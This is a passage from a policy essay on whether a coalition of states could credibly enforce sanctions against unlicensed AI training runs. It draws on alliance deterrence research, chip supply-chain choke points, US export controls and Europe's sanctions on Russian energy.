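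Governments also change. Patell and Guest point out that most models of costly signals assume a state's aims stay fixed, while in reality new people take office and old ones change their minds. They call this the type shift problem. A target planning a run three years ahead would have to predict the resolve of leaders who may not yet hold power. A refinery or a stockpile would probably outlast an election, but the resolve of the president who paid for it might not. If the next president valued punishment at 20 instead of 30, even a K of 25 would be too high.

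## How do military alliances deter together, and does their logic carry over?

Military alliances are the best-studied case of several governments jointly threatening a punishment that each would rather not carry out. Members of a defence pact promise to help any member that is attacked. A threat to fight on another country's behalf, which strategists call extended deterrence, is harder to believe than a threat to defend one's own territory. In 1961 the French president, Charles de Gaulle, asked John F. Kennedy whether the United States would really trade New York for Paris. Defense Priorities (2025), an American think tank that favours fewer commitments abroad, argues that Washington's promises to its allies exceed both its interests and its capabilities. Whether or not the United States should reduce its commitments, an attacker will consider how much the protected country matters to its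 protector.

A sanctions coalition has a similar difficulty. Its members would have to accept losses over a training run in another country, perhaps before the run had harmed anyone.

### How allies make their promises believable

A written obligation helps to the extent that it states when members must act and what they must do. In the Southeast Asia Treaty Organization, a Cold War pact, the United States limited its own duty to cases of communist aggression, so it owed Pakistan nothing under that treaty during Pakistan's 1971 war with India (Storm 2023, *Measuring alliance reliability*). Most American bilateral pacts are vague about the response, asking each party to "act to meet the common danger in accordance with its constitutional processes" without saying how, when or on what scale. Leppo's *Crafting Commitment* describes how states choose how precise to make a treaty and how closely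 to integrate their forces to manage the opposite fears that an ally will drag them into a war or abandon them.

Troops stationed where an attack would hit them make it harder for the defender to stay out. The American, British and French garrison in West Berlin was far too small to hold the city. Schelling explained that its purpose was to put soldiers where they could die, after which their governments could hardly stand aside. In the sanctions game, a garrison raises the defender's payoff from responding and lowers its payoff from backing down, and it does so before the crisis starts. Strategists call such a force a tripwire. Reiter and Paul Poast argued in 2021 that small tripwires deter poorly, because an attacker may seize what it wants before help arrives and a few deaths don't commit a government to war. In their view, a deployment has to be large enough to affect the fighting.

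Joint planning makes a response quicker and easier, because allies that share a headquarters, hold exercises and store equipment in each other's countries have less to arrange once an attack begins. The Strategist's opinion piece *Multinational combined joint force offers credible collective deterrence* (2025) urges Australia and its Indo-Pacific partners to set up a standing framework of this kind, and predicts that a looser coalition will fail to deter.

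A leading power also needs its own stake in protecting its allies. Good Authority, a political science site, gives several reasons the United States protects weaker countries. Conflicts abroad can be costly to American firms, allies offer concessions such as land for military bases, and alliances give Washington influence when its rivals negotiate with its partners. This stake doesn't always reassure allies. After Russia's invasion of Ukraine, President Joe Biden pledged to defend every inch of NATO territory, yet Poland raised its military budget by 60 per cent and asked to host American nuclear weapons, according to IGCC, a University of California research institute. *Retrenchment Signaling in Military Alliances* (2026) proposes that well-publicised signs that a great power is pulling back reduce confidence in its promises to weaker allies generally.

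Deterrence also depends on the victim's willingness to fight. Benson, Meirowitz and Ramsay (2014) examined moral hazard, the tendency of a protected state to take more risks because it won't bear all the consequences. In their model, moral hazard can itself deter attacks, though scholars usually treat it as a drawback of alliances. A state with an ally's resources behind it is more willing to fight back, and a potential attacker knows this.

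### Do defence pacts deter?

In *Do Alliances Deter Aggression?* (2003), Brett Ashley Leeds used data on pairs of states between 1816 and 1944 to test how different alliance promises affect the chance of a militarised dispute. A state whose allies had promised to defend it was less likely to face one. But a potential attacker was more likely to start one if outside states had promised to help it attack or to stay neutral. The finding on neutrality seems especially relevant to sanctions, because a target that expects large economies outside the coalition to keep trading with it has something close to a neutrality pact.

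Seung-Whan Choi's *Do Alliances Deter War?* (2025), which covers the nineteenth and twentieth centuries, likewise finds that alliances tend to deter war. But the effect may be modest. Even the type of alliance best suited to deterrence lowers the predicted chance of a militarised dispute by only about 18 per cent, and only when a major power protects a minor one.

These comparisons may understate how useful alliances are, because states often seek allies when they expect trouble and so may already face more danger than others. The comparisons could also overstate the benefit if states mostly ally with countries that nobody was likely to attack.

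Michael Kenwick, John Vasquez and Matthew Powers argue that defensive alliances provoke conflict, while Leeds and Jesse Johnson maintain that they deter it. *When Do Defensive Alliances Provoke Rather than Deter?* uses a formal model to identify which cases can distinguish the two effects, then re-analyses both camps' data without the cases that can't. The results suggest that alliances provoke conflict only where the states involved have no recent history of conflict or alliances, and deter it where they do. If the same were true of sanctions pledges, a coalition would have less reason to fear provoking an established rival than provoking a state with which its members had no quarrel.

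### How often do allies keep their word?

Two counts from the 1980s found that allies had honoured only 27 and 23 per cent of their commitments in war. Leeds, Andrew Long and Sara McLaughlin Mitchell then read what each treaty required and left out, for instance, pacts that promised only consultation and wars that fell outside a treaty's terms. They estimated that allies had honoured 74.5 per cent of their commitments between 1816 and 1945, and Leeds again put the figure at about 75 per cent in *Alliance Reliability in Times of War* (2003).

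In *Reassessing the fulfillment of alliance commitments in war* (2018), Molly Berkemeier and Matthew Fuhrmann extended the count to 2003 and found that allies honoured 50 per cent of their commitments. For defence pacts alone, the rate was 41.18 per cent, according to Storm. Much of the fall comes from recent decades. Their data contain 59 tests of an alliance from before 1945 and 43 from later. Storm also quotes a rate of 13.95 per cent for defence alliances without giving a period. That rate matches 6 honoured commitments out of 43, so it may cover the later tests. If it does, allies kept 36 of 59 commitments before 1945, or 61 per cent.

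These figures don't measure how likely a typical ally is to help, because an alliance enters the data only when one of its members is in an interstate war with at least 500 battle deaths within a year. Attackers presumably prefer victims whose allies look unreliable, so the most dependable alliances may never be tested. This can make alliances look much less reliable than they are. As an invented example, suppose that 800 of 1,000 alliances would be honoured 95 per cent of the time and the other 200 only 30 per cent of the time, for an average of 82 per cent. If attackers challenge 2 per cent of the dependable alliances and half of the weak ones, allies will keep their word in only about 39 per cent of the tests. Storm calculates that only 19 per cent of the defence alliances active between 1945 and 2003 faced such a test, compared with 53 per cent in the earlier period.

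Berkemeier and Fuhrmann's data also use a strict definition of honouring an alliance commitment. An ally has to join the war, which means losing at least 100 soldiers or contributing at least 1,000 troops. By this standard the United States has not honoured a single alliance commitment since 1945. In the Taiwan Strait crisis of 1958, which Storm examines, mainland China shelled islands held by the government in Taiwan. American warships escorted supply convoys and Washington sent Taiwan advanced missiles, and the shelling eased, but American forces did not join the fighting. Counting only fighting leaves out this help, even though it may have been enough. Sanctions also fall short of war, so we can infer little from the reliability figures about how often a coalition would impose them.

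### A leading power and its partners

In *Collective Deterrence*, Wolford, Landry and Galambos (2026) model what happens when several defenders have to rely on one another. A potential challenger decides whether to upset a status quo defended by a great power and any number of partners, and the defenders decide whether to fight in response. Each defender knows its own costs of war but not the others', so both the challenger and the defenders have to guess who will fight.

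Two kinds of failure can weaken such a coalition. Partners may free-ride, leaving the fighting to others, or they may hold back because they doubt that the others will fight. Which failure matters depends on how far the great power dominates the coalition. A small example, much simpler than the published model, shows why. Suppose the great power always fights and has two identical partners. Each partner values success at 100 and pays 20 if it fights. The coalition's chance of success depends on who takes part:

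| Who fights | With a weak leader | With a dominant leader |
| --- | --- | --- |
| The leader alone | 10% | 60% |
| The leader and one partner | 20% | 85% |
| The leader and both partners | 50% | 90% |

Under a weak leader, a partner that fights alone gains only 10 for its cost of 20, but it gains 30 if the other partner fights too. Each will therefore fight only if it thinks the other is more likely than not to fight, and both may stay out even though they would be better off fighting together. Under a dominant leader, for the same cost, a partner gains 25 if the other stays out but only 5 if the other fights, so it will fight only if it thinks the chance of the other fighting is below a quarter. Greater confidence that the other will fight therefore encourages a partner to fight under a weak leader but discourages it under a dominant one.

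Wolford and colleagues also find that raising the great power's payoff from war increases both deterrence and free-riding by its partners. Small contributions from partners are therefore not reliable evidence that a threat is weak, since they may result from everyone expecting the leader to act.

In the model, adding members to a coalition and making its members more capable have opposite effects on deterrence. One strengthens it and the other weakens it, depending on how dominant the great power is. For the dominant leader in the table, suppose the partners' costs vary slightly around 20 and each knows only its own. Each partner then fights about 25 per cent of the time, and the coalition's overall chance of success is about 71 per cent. Adding a third partner would raise the chance of success from 90 to 91 per cent if all three fought. But because each partner now has two others to rely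 on, each fights only about 13 per cent of the time, and the overall chance of success falls to about 69 per cent.

Suppose instead that the two original partners become stronger, so that the chance of success is 90 per cent if one of them fights and 95 per cent if both do. Each now has more reason to fight and does so about 40 per cent of the time, which brings the overall chance of success to 80 per cent. This single case can't reproduce the reversal that Wolford and colleagues find as dominance changes, but it shows why recruiting members differs from adding strength.

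Their last result is that uncertainty about the great power's own costs weakens deterrence when its commitment is strong, but can strengthen deterrence when its commitment is weak. Suppose the great power fights whenever its cost is below 50. A challenger that knows the cost is between 30 and 40 is certain to meet resistance. If it knows only that the cost is between 10 and 60, with every value equally likely, the chance of resistance falls to 80 per cent. A challenger that puts the cost between 55 and 65 expects no resistance, but widening that range to between 35 and 85 raises the chance to 30 per cent. An unpredictable leader creates this kind of uncertainty, and Wolford and colleagues use the model to explain why American allies in Europe and East Asia responded differently to Donald Trump's election in 2016.

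In AI licensing, how much a few members dominate the coalition would probably depend on the penalty. The United States and a few chip-making partners could enforce a chip embargo largely by themselves, so the other members would be tempted to leave enforcement to them. Cutting off general trade with a large economy would require many big economies to act together, and each would want to know that the others were going ahead.

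Melin (2022), in *Core Formation in Asymmetric Deterring Groups*, reaches a related conclusion about whether a group can agree on a serious threat at all. In his model, each member commits to an amount of retaliation, which it carries out only if aggression occurs. With four or more identical members, some subgroup would always do better by leaving, however the group shares the benefits.

Putting sample values into Melin's formulas shows why a member might be tempted to leave an alliance. With four members who each lose 5 from an act of aggression and have a retaliatory capability of 0.2, full cooperation reduces the chance of aggression to about 2.6 per cent and each member's expected loss to 0.62. A member that leaves while the other three keep cooperating expects to lose only 0.49. If all four act separately, the chance of aggression rises to 24 per cent and each expects to lose 1.43.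 A single member with enough capability, or a strong enough incentive to deter, can often hold even a very large group together. But Melin assumes that members are bound by their commitments, so his model can't show whether they would honour a pledge they were free to break.

*The Effective Power of Military Coalitions* (2025), by Brenton Kenkel and Kristopher Ramsay, uses a single model of bargaining and fighting between coalitions, estimated from records of how international disputes escalated and ended. Kenkel and Ramsay argue that a coalition's effective power depends on its members' effort as well as their resources, and that it is not the sum of the members' power because partners free-ride and compete with each other. In their estimates, demographic and economic characteristics influence military effectiveness most, with regime type and geopolitics mattering less. Adding up members'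 shares of world trade or chip production would likewise be the wrong way to measure a licensing coalition's leverage. Competition between partners could be worse in a licensing coalition than in war, since the members' companies may be rivals for the target's market.

### What a consensus rule does to the threat

Some coalitions also have to vote before they act. Aambø (2026), in *Collective deterrence as a classification problem*, imagines an alliance that owns its weapons jointly and decides together whether to retaliate. The attacker weighs its gain against the chance of retaliation, as in the sanctions game, except that retaliation also cancels the gain. If the gain equals the harm retaliation would do to the attacker, the chance of retaliation must be at least 50 per cent to deter the attack.

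If each of four members has an 80 per cent chance of voting to retaliate after a real attack, a consensus rule gives only a 41 per cent chance of retaliation, so the attack goes ahead. Requiring three votes instead raises the chance to 82 per cent, and the threat deters the attacker. The lower threshold also increases the risk of punishing an innocent state. If each member has a 10 per cent chance of voting to retaliate on a false alarm, the chance of mistaken retaliation rises from 0.01 per cent to 0.37 per cent. In Aambø's simulations of four-member coalitions, equal votes generally did best at separating real attacks from false alarms, leaving the decision to one member did worst, and a majority was usually the best threshold.

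The calculation assumes that members decide independently. Aambø concedes that real allies share intelligence and influence one another. If all four members always voted the same way, requiring consensus would not lower the chance of retaliation, which would be 80 per cent under either rule. In the MIRI draft, individual parties impose sanctions, so no single veto could block them.

### An alliance or a collective actor?

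An alliance defends its own members. In *Collective actor deterrence*, a chapter of the 2003 book *Deterrence Now*, Patrick Morgan distinguishes this from deterrence by a "collective actor", a group of states "established and designed to decide and act for the general welfare". Such a group tries to keep the peace throughout a region or the world, including among states that are not allied with any of its members. His leading example is the UN Security Council, which he describes as an institutionalised concert of great powers.

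A licensing coalition's stated purpose would be to protect everyone from a dangerous system, and in the MIRI draft a council of powerful states would run it, much as in Morgan's example. But its members would also have their own interests in who leads in AI. A target that suspected them of using safety as an excuse to stay ahead might expect sanctions even if it complied.

The mixture could make enforcement easier or harder, depending on what the members believe. A government convinced that an unlicensed run might kill its own citizens would impose sanctions in self-defense, with a motive at least as strong as a state has for defending an ally. Members that consider the danger speculative would be enforcing a general rule at their own expense. The target would have reason to find out how many members hold each view.

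### Where the comparison holds and where it fails

The two kinds of pledge differ in several ways that affect whether a target would believe them:

| | Defence pact | Sanctions against unlicensed training |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Victim | A particular state under attack | Possibly everyone, but nobody in particular when training starts |
| Trigger | Armed attack | A run above the limit without approval |
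| Duration | Until the fighting ends | Until the target complies, perhaps for years |
| Reversibility | Deaths are permanent | Governments can lift most penalties |
| Opting out | Very hard for the state under attack | Possible for every member |
| In place of stationed troops | Not needed | Inspectors, automatic penalties or control over chips |

The mechanism that Benson and colleagues describe is missing here because an unlicensed training run has no particular victim. In a defence pact, the attacked state will usually resist, and its allies need only decide whether to join a war that has already begun. No member of the licensing coalition has to respond to a training run as an attacked state does to an invasion. The closest substitute is probably a military rival of the target, which would fear the new system most and might impose sanctions without waiting for others. Its early action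 would help, but other governments might then treat the dispute as a matter between the two rivals.

A FLOP limit is more exact than the phrase "armed attack", but violations are harder to detect. Members have to infer the size of a training run from chips, electricity use and intelligence reports, and a reluctant government can always ask for better evidence. It would have less room to do so after an invasion. Armed attacks can need interpretation too. NATO has invoked its collective defence clause only once, after the attacks of 11 September 2001, which were carried out by terrorists rather than another state's army.

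Sanctions may also have to last longer than the members' interest in them. If a coalition must renew its penalties ten times and each renewal has a 95 per cent chance of passing, the chance that they survive all ten is only about 60 per cent. Wars can be long too, but it is hard to withdraw an army during the fighting. Changes in power among the members also strain a coalition. *Collective Deterrence in the Shadow of Shifting Power* reports that in 12 of 26 war-winning coalitions since 1815, at least two members later went to war with each other. A powerful defeated enemy could give the winners a reason to keep cooperating. A coalition led by the United States and China would need fear of uncontrolled AI to do the same, despite the two countries' many other disagreements.

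Governments can commit to sanctions more readily than to war because they can lift sanctions later. But this also helps the target, which can hope to outlast the sanctions and keep the system it trained. The commitment is less frightening than a promise to fight, but also easier to back out of, because a member can delay, grant exemptions or enforce the rules loosely without the public disgrace of leaving an ally to be conquered.

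Finding a substitute for stationed troops is harder. Troops stationed in an ally's territory make an attack impossible to overlook, and their deaths would put pressure on the country that sent them to respond. Expelling inspectors from the target's data centres would also be an unmistakable warning, but it would do less to compel a response. North Korea expelled international nuclear inspectors at the end of 2002, nearly four years before the Security Council imposed sanctions. A law that imposed sanctions automatically would be a closer substitute for troops. A coalition could also sell chips that stop working unless the supplier regularly renews their authorisation. The supplier would then punish a violator by letting the authorisation lapse, although this would work only on chips the coalition had sold and only if the target couldn't disable the control.

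The great advantage of sanctions over war is that they are less risky. They rarely lead to deaths among the coalition members' people and are much less likely to start a nuclear exchange, so a government can be willing to impose them over a danger for which it would never fight. A smaller penalty is easier to bear, but it may deter just as well if the target finds the threat more believable. Suppose the coalition has an 80 per cent chance of detecting a training run. If war would inflict a loss of 1,500 on the target, and the coalition has a 10 per cent chance of going to war after detecting the run, the target's expected loss is 120. Sanctions that would inflict a loss of 250 produce the same expected loss if the coalition has a 60 per cent chance of imposing them after detection.

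Partial participation is also more useful in a sanctions coalition than in a military alliance. A small army sent alone against a large one may achieve nothing, and a government that expects this has good reason to wait for its allies. But a country that makes an essential chip component can stop selling it to the target before the other members agree to act, and the target loses that component at once unless it has a stockpile or another supplier.

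## Who would bear the cost of the sanctions?

A country that stops selling an essential chip component to the target also loses the income from those sales. States can cut off only the trade they have, so the states best placed to hurt a target are often the ones that earn the most from trading with it. The sanctions game above used a single K, the cost of punishing, for the whole coalition. In practice each member has its own K, and sanctions that are worthwhile for the group can be a net loss for the member whose participation matters most.

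Coalition members can lose money in three ways. Their firms may export less to the target. The target may retaliate, possibly against an industry that had nothing to do with the sanctions. Manufacturers may also pay more for materials and parts that the target used to supply. A government can estimate the lost exports in advance from company accounts, but it has to guess at the other two losses.

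### Choke points in the chip supply chain

Making an AI chip requires firms in several countries. One firm, most often Nvidia, designs the circuit. A foundry, which makes chips for other firms, prints the circuit onto silicon wafers with lithography machines, using extreme ultraviolet (EUV) light for the finest patterns. Other tools coat, etch and inspect the wafers. The processor also needs high-bandwidth memory (HBM), stacks of memory chips beside it that supply data fast enough to avoid delays.

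The market positions below are estimates. The sales figures are for 2024 or the nearest financial year.

| Stage | Main suppliers | Market position | Dependence on China |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Lithography | ASML (Netherlands) | The only maker of EUV machines | 36% of revenue |
| Wafer coating | Tokyo Electron (Japan) | About 90% | Over 40% of revenue |
| Other wafer tools | Applied Materials and Lam Research (United States), Tokyo Electron | Most of the market between them | 37% of revenue at Applied Materials, 42% at Lam |
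| Fabrication | TSMC (Taiwan) | About 90% of the most advanced processors | 11% of revenue |
| HBM | SK Hynix and Samsung (South Korea), Micron (United States) | Nearly all of it between them | About a third of South Korea's chip exports |
| AI chip design | Nvidia (United States) | Roughly 80% or more | 13% of revenue |

The toolmakers depend on China far more than Nvidia or TSMC does, and some are based in much smaller economies. ASML sold about €10.2 billion of goods and services to China in 2024, equal to roughly 0.9 per cent of Dutch GDP. That share is about fifteen times as large as the one for Nvidia, whose sales there were worth about $17 billion, or 0.06 per cent of American GDP. France or Canada would benefit as much as the Netherlands from stopping a dangerous training run in China, but would lose no lithography sales.

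A supplier with a monopoly loses somewhat less from sanctions relative to the damage it does. A chip factory can't produce anything without lithography machines, so each euro of sales that ASML gives up can cost its customer many euros of output. But much of this advantage has already been used against China. The Dutch government has never let ASML ship an EUV machine there, so a new pledge to withhold them would cost the Netherlands nothing and take nothing more from China. ASML could still withhold older machines, spare parts and servicing, but these bring in most of its income. If the target were a country that imports finished chips, such as a Gulf state, Nvidia would lose the most.

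### Bringing the Netherlands and Japan into line

The nearest real case is the American effort to keep advanced chips from China. The United States wants the same countries to give up the same sales as they would under the sanctions, though not to punish a particular training run. It imposed its first broad controls on 7 October 2022, before its partners had agreed to any. The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) says the controls are meant to restrict China's ability to buy advanced computing chips and to manufacture chips critical for military advantage.

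American toolmakers expected to lose sales first. Applied Materials warned that the rules could cost it up to $2.5 billion in sales over the next financial year, and Lam Research gave a similar figure. Their Dutch and Japanese competitors could still sell to the same customers, so the US government wanted the Netherlands and Japan to adopt matching controls. If they refused, it might restrict their exports anyway. The United States claims authority over many foreign products made with American technology under the foreign direct product rule, and the Dutch company ASML builds the light sources for its EUV machines in San Diego.

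The American, Japanese and Dutch governments reached an understanding in January 2023 and never published it. Japan's controls covered 23 types of equipment and took effect in July. The Dutch controls followed in September, nearly eleven months after the American ones, and ASML could keep shipping until the end of the year under licences it already held.

Chinese customers used the delay in the controls to buy more machines from ASML. China's share of ASML's machine sales rose from 8 per cent in the first quarter of 2023 to 46 per cent in the third, and reached 49 per cent in early 2024. ASML attributed much of the rise to filling old orders, but its customers also had good reason to buy before the rules tightened. Its annual sales to China rose from €2.9 billion in 2022 to €10.2 billion in 2024. ASML had seemed the most exposed firm, but it did very well out of the first two years of controls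 because the delay and the narrow list of banned machines spared both it and its customers.

In December 2024 the United States extended its export controls to high-bandwidth memory (HBM). The law firm Squire Patton Boggs notes that the same rule allowed limited exports to less advanced factories, so that American companies could keep selling older technology. The package also exempted Dutch and Japanese firms, but not South Korean ones, from its new claims of jurisdiction over foreign-made chipmaking tools, because the Dutch and Japanese governments now had controls of their own. Having cooperated, those two governments could at least decide for themselves which machines to withhold.

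Nvidia likewise lost little at first. It designed weaker chips that stayed within the limits, and its annual sales to China rose from $7.1 billion before the controls to $17.1 billion three years later. It took a serious loss only in April 2025, when the US government began to require a licence for the H20, a chip Nvidia had designed for Chinese buyers. The company took a $4.5 billion charge for inventory it could no longer sell and supplies it had promised to buy. Investors had expected wider damage. Economists at the Federal Reserve Bank of New York estimated that American suppliers affected by export controls on Chinese customers lost about $130 billion in market value when the government announced the restrictions.

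Washington then tried to recover some of the trade. BIS's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) replaced a presumption of denial for certain chip licences with case-by-case review. One condition, printed in the Federal Register (2026), limited shipments of a product to China and Macau to half of what the supplier shipped to US customers. Ten months later, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent described a "paucity of orders" for the H200, the best Nvidia chip China could buy under licence, as Chinese companies built up their own supply, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*. Exporters that expect to lose sales only while sanctions last may lose the customers permanently.

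### Retaliation against somebody else

In May 2023 China barred operators of its critical infrastructure from buying Micron's memory chips. The company said this put a low double-digit percentage of its worldwide revenue at risk. On 3 July, three days after the Dutch government published its rules, Beijing announced that exporters of gallium and germanium would need licences. Makers of chips, fibre optics and infrared equipment use these metals. China then produced about 98 per cent of the world's raw gallium and about 60 per cent of its germanium. Chinese customs recorded no exports of either metal in August. On 3 December 2024, a day after the HBM rule, Beijing banned sales of both metals and of antimony to the United States.

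A Chinese ban on mineral exports may cost the American economy little overall. The US Geological Survey estimated that a complete ban on gallium and germanium exports would lower American GDP by about $3.4 billion, roughly 0.01 per cent. But a shortage of even a cheap material can stop a production line. When China began licensing exports of seven rare-earth elements in April 2025, in retaliation for American tariffs, carmakers ran short of magnets and Ford shut a Chicago plant for a week. That October, after the Dutch government had taken control of the Chinese-owned chipmaker Nexperia, China blocked exports from the company's Chinese factory, and Honda had to stop production in Mexico.

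Retaliation has also made the United States retreat. In September 2025 it extended its export restrictions to companies at least half owned by firms it had already blacklisted. Ten days later China announced much wider controls on rare earths, and in November the two governments suspended both measures for a year. A state planning an unlicensed training run could conclude that it doesn't need to match the coalition's total economic power if it supplies a few inputs that members can't replace quickly. It could withhold those inputs from whichever member seems least committed.

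### The November 2026 rule on rented chips

After 2023, Chinese companies could not lawfully buy the most advanced American chips, but they could apparently rent time on them in other countries. According to The National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026), Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia and Thailand became regular top-ten importers of AI chips because companies built data centres there to serve Chinese customers. In mid-November 2026, BIS (2026) announced a rule to stop restricted companies from getting round its chip controls by renting computing power abroad. According to the announcement, the Treasury and the National Security Council directed and wrote the rule.

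The rule took effect on 19 November. As Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) explains, exporters need a licence for advanced chips if they know a data centre will use them to provide a large amount of computing to companies based in China, Macau or another country under an American arms embargo, or to their subsidiaries. The threshold is 12 million units of total processing performance, a measure that combines a chip's speed with the precision of its calculations. It applies to a single data centre or several linked ones. Data centres already selling this much had 90 days to obtain a licence. The rule also covers chips installed earlier if the owner later starts using them for such customers, according to The National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026).

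The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026), citing TechCrunch, reports that the threshold equals about 750 H100s. Running at half their nominal speed, that many chips would reach 10^24 FLOP, the ceiling in the MIRI draft, in about a month. A Chinese company could therefore rent slightly less than the threshold and still complete a run that the draft would prohibit. The rule depends mainly on who the customer is and does not take into account the size of any one training run. It is poorly suited to licensing, but it shows how far American jurisdiction can extend into other countries' data centres.

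It also puts much of the cost on those countries. Advanced chips bound for Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil now need a licence, unless the recipient has its headquarters or ultimate parent in the United States and the exporter files reports. An American cloud company in Malaysia therefore has an advantage over a Malaysian one. Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026) also lists the United Arab Emirates as a destination for which exporters need a licence, except for certain preapproved entities, and warns of immediate disruption for Israeli chip designers that lack prior approval.

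Washington offers these countries little compensation. Asianet Newsable's *US Tightens Restrictions On Remote Access To Advanced AI Computing Power* reports that licensing officials will consider how well a destination enforces its own export controls and coordinates with BIS. The Commerce Department may restrict imports from countries that tolerate evasion. This pressure is much cheaper for the United States than paying partners, and it may work with states that need American chips. It would be less suitable for a coalition whose members are supposed to have agreed to the penalties.

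China responded within a day. Its Commerce Ministry threatened countermeasures if the United States persisted (Global Times, *China strongly opposes US restrictions on remote access to advanced semiconductors*, 2026), and its Foreign Ministry called the rule economic coercion and "long-arm jurisdiction" (Global Times, *Chinese FM slams new US rule curbing China's access to AI chips*). Neither ministry named a specific measure. Data-centre owners in Southeast Asia are therefore exposed to US penalties for serving Chinese customers and possibly to Chinese penalties for dropping them.

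### Depending on the leader

Partners of the United States had another reason for caution by then. On 12 June 2026 the US government ordered Anthropic to suspend all foreign nationals' access to its two newest models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026) says that the order covered the company's own foreign employees and gave no specific details of the security concern. Anthropic understood that officials were worried about a way around Fable 5's safeguards. According to Techzine's *EU investigates control directive of Anthropic AI models*, the company switched both models off for everyone because it had no technically feasible way to sort users by nationality.

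The order treated Canada, France, Germany, Italy, Japan and the United Kingdom like any other foreign country (The News International, *Why did Trump just cut allied nations off from Anthropic AI?*, 2026). *US pulls the 'kill-switch' on Anthropic's Fable 5 AI models* (Martindale, 2026) describes alarm among European and Canadian leaders. A European Commission spokesman said emergency measures must "not be discriminatory against partners" and called the episode a further reason for Europe to strengthen its technological sovereignty (The Decoder, *Anthropic shutdown sparks sovereignty debate across Europe*). The US government soon lifted the restrictions, and Anthropic restored access on 1 July (Atlantic Council, *Country-based AI controls are failing. The spyware industry demonstrates why*, 2026).

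The interruption lasted less than three weeks, but it could affect how much allies value membership of an American-led scheme. At the G7 summit a few days after the order, leaders discussed giving "trusted partners" access to advanced American models, The Indian Express reports. Such access could be a valuable reward for enforcing a licensing rule. But French President Emmanuel Macron said nobody would pay for American models that might go dark at any moment. Access is worth less to a government weighing it against the permanent loss of an export market if the United States can withdraw it overnight.

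Allies have not turned against American leadership itself. Canadian Prime Minister Mark Carney reportedly agreed at the same summit that the United States could lead an AI coalition. European researchers quoted by The Decoder drew opposite conclusions from the shutdown. Gitta Kutyniok of LMU Munich wanted a joint European effort, like Airbus, to build models and chips. Paul Röttger of the Oxford Internet Institute thought Europe could not compete with models like these and should secure access through contracts, backed by credible threats over trade. If governments follow Kutyniok's advice, they will depend less on Washington and may find it easier to stand up to a coalition leader that breaks the rules. But they will also create more frontier developers for the coalition to police, and more governments will have a domestic developer to protect.

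### Exemptions for Russian oil and gas

European sanctions on Russia after its full-scale invasion of Ukraine in February 2022 show how uneven dependence can give some coalition members leverage over the rest, even when they largely agree on the aim. In 2021 the European Union bought about 45 per cent of its imported gas and over a quarter of its imported crude oil from Russia. Russia supplied more than half of Germany's gas and most of Hungary's and Slovakia's, but only about a tenth of Spain's. EU sanctions need unanimity, so the most dependent members could demand concessions in return for their votes.

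The EU banned Russian coal in April 2022, with a four-month transition. The Commission proposed an oil ban on 4 May, and member states took until 3 June to adopt it. The ban took effect six months later for seaborne crude and eight months later for refined products. Hungary, Slovakia and Czechia could keep buying crude by pipeline with no end date, and Bulgaria could import it by sea until the end of 2024. Greece, Cyprus and Malta, which have large shipping industries, got the Commission to drop a proposed ban on carrying Russian oil to other countries. The Centre for Research on Energy and Clean Air estimated that EU countries paid Russia about €57 billion for fossil fuels in the first hundred days of the war.

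Gas was even harder to sanction. The EU did not ban Russian pipeline gas in 2022, and Russia itself cut most of the supply. The European wholesale price, which had been about €20 per megawatt-hour for much of the previous decade, briefly passed €300 that August. Member states did not agree to ban Russian liquefied gas until October 2025, with the last contracts to end in January 2027, almost five years after the invasion.

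Some of the reluctance rested on exaggerated fears. In March 2022 a group of economists led by Rüdiger Bachmann estimated that an immediate end to Russian energy imports would cost Germany between 0.5 and 3 per cent of GDP. Chancellor Olaf Scholz dismissed such calculations as irresponsible. After the gas stopped, German output fell by less than 1 per cent in 2023. This only partly supports the estimate, because Germany had gained several months to fill its gas storage and then had a mild winter. But a government deciding whether to impose sanctions acts on the cost it fears, and the industries that expect to lose have an incentive to overstate that cost.

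The pipeline exemptions affected Czechia and Hungary differently. Czechia paid roughly €60 million to enlarge its connection to a pipeline from Italy and stopped using Russian crude in 2025. Hungary instead increased Russia's share of its crude imports from 61 per cent before the invasion to 86 per cent in 2024, according to CREA and the Center for the Study of Democracy, a Bulgarian research institute. Hungary had no reason to prepare for losing this cheap oil because its exemption had no end date.

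### Paying a reluctant supplier

A coalition can try to share the cost instead of excusing those who bear most of it. Suppose a supplier state gains 5 from enforcing the licensing rule and loses 12 from reduced trade and retaliation, while a partner gains 10 and loses 2. Enforcement leaves the two better off by 1 in total, but the supplier is 7 worse off and will refuse. The partner is 8 better off, so if it pays the supplier any amount between 7 and 8, both come out ahead. A payment of 7.5 would give each a net gain of 0.5.

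This bargain could easily fail. If retaliation raises the supplier's loss from 12 to 14, it needs more than 9 from the partner, which has only 8 to give. The partner also can't observe the supplier's true loss. A supplier that would lose only 10 may claim it would lose 12, and a partner that suspects exaggeration may offer only 6 to a supplier that really would lose 12. Hungary's negotiations over the oil ban partly resembled this. In May 2022 it sought around €750 million to adapt its refining and pipelines, and then its foreign minister said modernising its whole energy system would cost €15 billion to €18 billion.

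The supplier also has to believe the promise of compensation. Once it has cut off its trade, the partner already has its benefit of 10 and would save money by not paying. If the promise is 7.5, the supplier should enforce only if it thinks the chance of payment is above 93 per cent. Even a promise of 8, the most the partner could afford, requires a chance of 87.5 per cent. The promise may therefore have to be far more credible than the threat of sanctions, which needed a credibility of only 50 per cent to deter the target in the earlier example.

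Putting the money into a fund in advance removes that doubt, but the supplier could then take the payment and quietly exempt its exporters from the sanctions. To limit this risk, the fund could release the money monthly, after checking customs records, so that neither side would risk much more than a month's loss at a time. A supplier that had permanently lost a customer would still worry about what happened when the payments ended.

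Governments have paid compensation of this kind before. Article 50 of the UN Charter gives a state with special economic problems from Security Council measures only a right to consult the Council. Twenty-one states invoked it over the embargo on Iraq that followed the 1990 invasion of Kuwait. The substantial aid came from a separate group of donors, organised by the United States, which committed more than $10 billion to Egypt, Turkey and Jordan, the states whose cooperation the donors most needed. A coalition on AI would probably also concentrate its payments on a few countries, such as the Netherlands, Japan and South Korea, and leave other exporters to absorb their own losses.

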